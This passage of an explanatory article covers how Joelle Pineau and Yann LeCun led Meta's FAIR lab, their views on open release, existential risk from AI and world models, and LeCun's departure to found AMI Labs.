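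LeCun had described the job in much the same way while he held it. In July 2025, Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence lab. LeCun responded that his role at FAIR had always been "focused on long-term AI research and building the next AI paradigms", according to Briefly's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role*. He had an obvious reason to say so that week, since Zhao appeared to be replacing him. But he had already told Quartz in 2018 that his expertise lay in setting research goals and working with researchers on new techniques.

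In *Building Connections Through Open Research*, a June 2024 podcast interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, Pineau said that she led FAIR across its labs and listed what "my teams" were working on. She has also described her role as creating the conditions for researchers to succeed, rather than assigning every problem herself. If that is how she ran FAIR, the researchers chose many of their own projects, and neither she nor LeCun dictated the lab's work in detail.

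Neither Pineau nor LeCun seems to have managed the other. LeCun reported to Chris Cox until mid-2025, according to *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025), and Pineau also reported to Cox. Cox would presumably have had to settle any important disagreement between them.

LeCun's influence over the lab had limits. He told MIT Technology Review that cutting FAIR's robotics group was a strategic mistake, but added that he was not the director of FAIR. He gave the cut as an example of Zuckerberg's decisions that he might not have agreed with, and did not mention Pineau. She still listed robotics among her teams' work in June 2024, so the cut probably came in her last year or after she left. LeCun did take some part in management. He helped choose Jérôme Pesenti in 2018, and Meta told Goldman that he, Cox and Pineau were looking for her successor in April 2025.

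Pineau and LeCun have said little publicly about working together. In a 2023 Meta post for FAIR's tenth anniversary, Pineau credited LeCun and Zuckerberg with assembling the lab's first team. She and LeCun appeared together that year on Andrew Bosworth's podcast, in an episode called *The Future of AI Research*. Meta's summary covers the lab's early work and the need for patience with unpredictable research, but not how the two shared the leadership. Nearly all the evidence comes from company statements and from interviews with Pineau or LeCun, who had little reason to air disagreements while they worked at Meta. There seems to be no published account of them arguing over a hire, a budget or a project, or of how they would have resolved such a dispute.

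LeCun was the better-known voice, although he told Quartz in 2018 that he was happy to give up being the company's AI evangelist. Pineau also spoke for the lab, especially about releasing its work. When she resigned, Fortune (2025) called her the face of Meta's open-source approach in its headline for an Associated Press story.

### Openness

LeCun set three conditions for joining the company, years before Pineau arrived. As he recalled over lunch with Heikkilä in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, he would keep his job at New York University, he would not move to California, and the new lab would publish its results. Pineau inherited the policy of open research, and she defends it mostly by arguing that it helps a lab do good research.

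Pineau told MIT Sloan Management Review that researchers who expect outsiders to examine their work set a higher standard from the start. They choose data and test models more carefully, and they think harder about safety and privacy. Openness also helped FAIR recruit and keep people, because scientists are used to building on others' work and want to contribute in return. She thought openness did Meta little harm, since the strength of its products came from the people using them and not from "a secret sauce about AI". Outsiders had also improved the models. Thousands had built their own versions of Llama, some for new languages, and others had found flaws or faster ways to train it.

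The last of these claims is the easiest to check, because anyone can count the versions. The claim about quality is plausible, but she offered no comparison with labs that publish less.

LeCun's argument is mainly about who controls the technology. He told TIME in January 2024 that people would soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and that they could not depend on one company's closed system for it. He drew a comparison with Wikipedia, which works because people all over the world write it. He also argued that people need varied assistants for the same reason they need a varied press. Two months later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else".

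Both accepted that open release carries some risk, but Pineau sounded more cautious. She said that Meta often released its research models but not necessarily the ones running in its products, because releasing those could invite attacks. She also wanted a wider public discussion, including governments, about the most capable models. LeCun cited a RAND Corporation report which found that the models of the time did not make it easier to plan a biological weapon. He said this was because they "can't invent new things", which is no longer true of current models. He favoured releasing more powerful systems as widely as possible, so that well-meaning developers would stay ahead of everyone else.

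No source reports that this led to arguments over particular releases, though it could have. They agreed on Llama. LeCun insisted that Meta release it openly, according to Heikkilä, and Pineau had also championed open access to such models.

### Existential risk

When asked in 2024 whether AI might threaten humanity's existence, Pineau said she did not spend much time planning for it. She found the scenarios too abstract to study rigorously and called them "excellent stories in terms of science fiction". She preferred to work on harms researchers could measure, such as face-detection systems that perform worse for some groups and language models that favour English.

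Pineau explained how a model can make the bias in its data worse. Training reduces the model's average error, so it does well on typical cases and worse on unusual ones. Developers often judge it by a single overall score. A system that is right 95% of the time can still fail one group badly, and nobody will notice unless they check the results for each group. FAIR had worked on ways to measure such bias and on watermarks that help people identify AI-generated material.

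LeCun called warnings of existential risk from AI "preposterous". He told TIME that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and cited himself as someone with "no desire to be anyone's boss". He argued that people want to dominate because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies. Developers set an AI system's goals, he said, and would have no reason to include domination because nobody would buy the result.

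His interviewer asked what would happen if someone built a system to dominate anyway. LeCun replied that smarter, better-behaved systems would stop it, much as police stop criminals. This assumes that the defenders will have the stronger systems, which is hard to guarantee if everyone can download the same models. His argument also doesn't address a common worry among AI safety researchers that a system with no urge to dominate might still seek power because power is useful for some other goal.

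Pineau's position does not depend on LeCun's argument. She said that catastrophe scenarios were too hypothetical to support good science or good policy, but she did not say that a catastrophe was impossible. Both views still gave FAIR a reason to focus on present systems and their faults.

### Research direction

LeCun thinks that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however much text and computing power companies give them. One of his arguments compares a model's training data with what a young child sees. A large model of early 2024 had trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, at roughly two bytes each. A person would need 170,000 years to read those 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of information through the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, the child has taken in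 about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the model.

When TIME's interviewer objected that text contains the history of human knowledge, LeCun answered that most of what people know is not in text, and that they learn it from experience, much of it before they can speak. He is probably right that much of common sense comes this way, but the calculation doesn't prove it. Much of what a child sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them.

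LeCun's alternative is advanced machine intelligence, or AMI, which he pronounces like the French word for "friend". He prefers the name to "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is quite specialized. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a Paris talk in which he said such systems would learn how the world works from sensory input such as video, remember what they had learned, and plan actions to meet an objective. He calls this internal understanding a world model.

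At Meta, LeCun developed a method for training AI models called joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A model that generates video has to predict every detail, including unpredictable ones such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. A model trained with JEPA instead turns the video into an abstract summary and predicts how the summary will change, so it can learn that a dropped ball falls without predicting how the leaves move.

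LeCun has kept to his view, telling an audience in April 2026 that large language models were not the future of AI, as Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports. But he had conceded to MIT Technology Review that the newest systems are no longer pure language models, because developers combine them with perception systems and problem-solving code. That makes his prediction hard to test, because if such a combination reached human-level intelligence, people could argue for years about whether the language model was responsible.

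Pineau backed several approaches. The teams she described in 2024 worked on images and video, written and spoken language, robotics, and what she called core principles of intelligence, such as how a system forms memories. Others used AI to search for materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air. Her anniversary post also covered LeCun's programme. She predicted that world models would become increasingly common and help overcome the limits of existing AI. She also expected many different AIs "rather than a single AGI", two months before Zuckerberg made general intelligence Meta's stated goal. But she was more hopeful than LeCun about large general-purpose models and called their rise "just the beginning".

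LeCun set FAIR's research direction, but evidently not everyone worked on his programme, and Llama is the best evidence of how loosely he directed the lab. FAIR built it, and LeCun backed its open release, although he did not think language models were a path to human-level intelligence. In April 2025, as FAIR's interim head, he told Goldman that the lab was "refocusing" on advanced machine intelligence. Meta described the same work as a "continued focus", so the change may have begun under Pineau or been mostly one of emphasis, rather than LeCun narrowing her portfolio as soon as she resigned.

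### LeCun leaves Meta

LeCun announced his departure less than six months after Pineau's last day. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new superintelligence division. LeCun now reported to Wang instead of Cox. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, Smith reports.

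LeCun played down the change of manager when he spoke to Heikkilä. He said Wang did not tell him what to do, because "you don't tell a researcher what to do". But he also called Wang inexperienced in research and said that staying had become politically difficult. He said Zuckerberg liked his work on world models, but the people Meta had hired for its superintelligence push were "completely LLM-pilled". He thought some of his colleagues wanted him to stop saying in public that language models were a dead end, and he refused. He also had a commercial reason to leave, since his research had possible uses in jet engines and heavy industry that did not interest Meta. This is LeCun's own account, given while he was raising money for a company based on the view that language models are a dead end.

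LeCun confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years, according to Fortune (2025). His start-up, AMI Labs, would continue his FAIR research programme. Meta planned to partner with the start-up but not to invest in it. LeCun became executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, a former colleague from Meta, became chief executive. "I can't be a CEO," LeCun told Heikkilä, explaining that he was too disorganized and too old.
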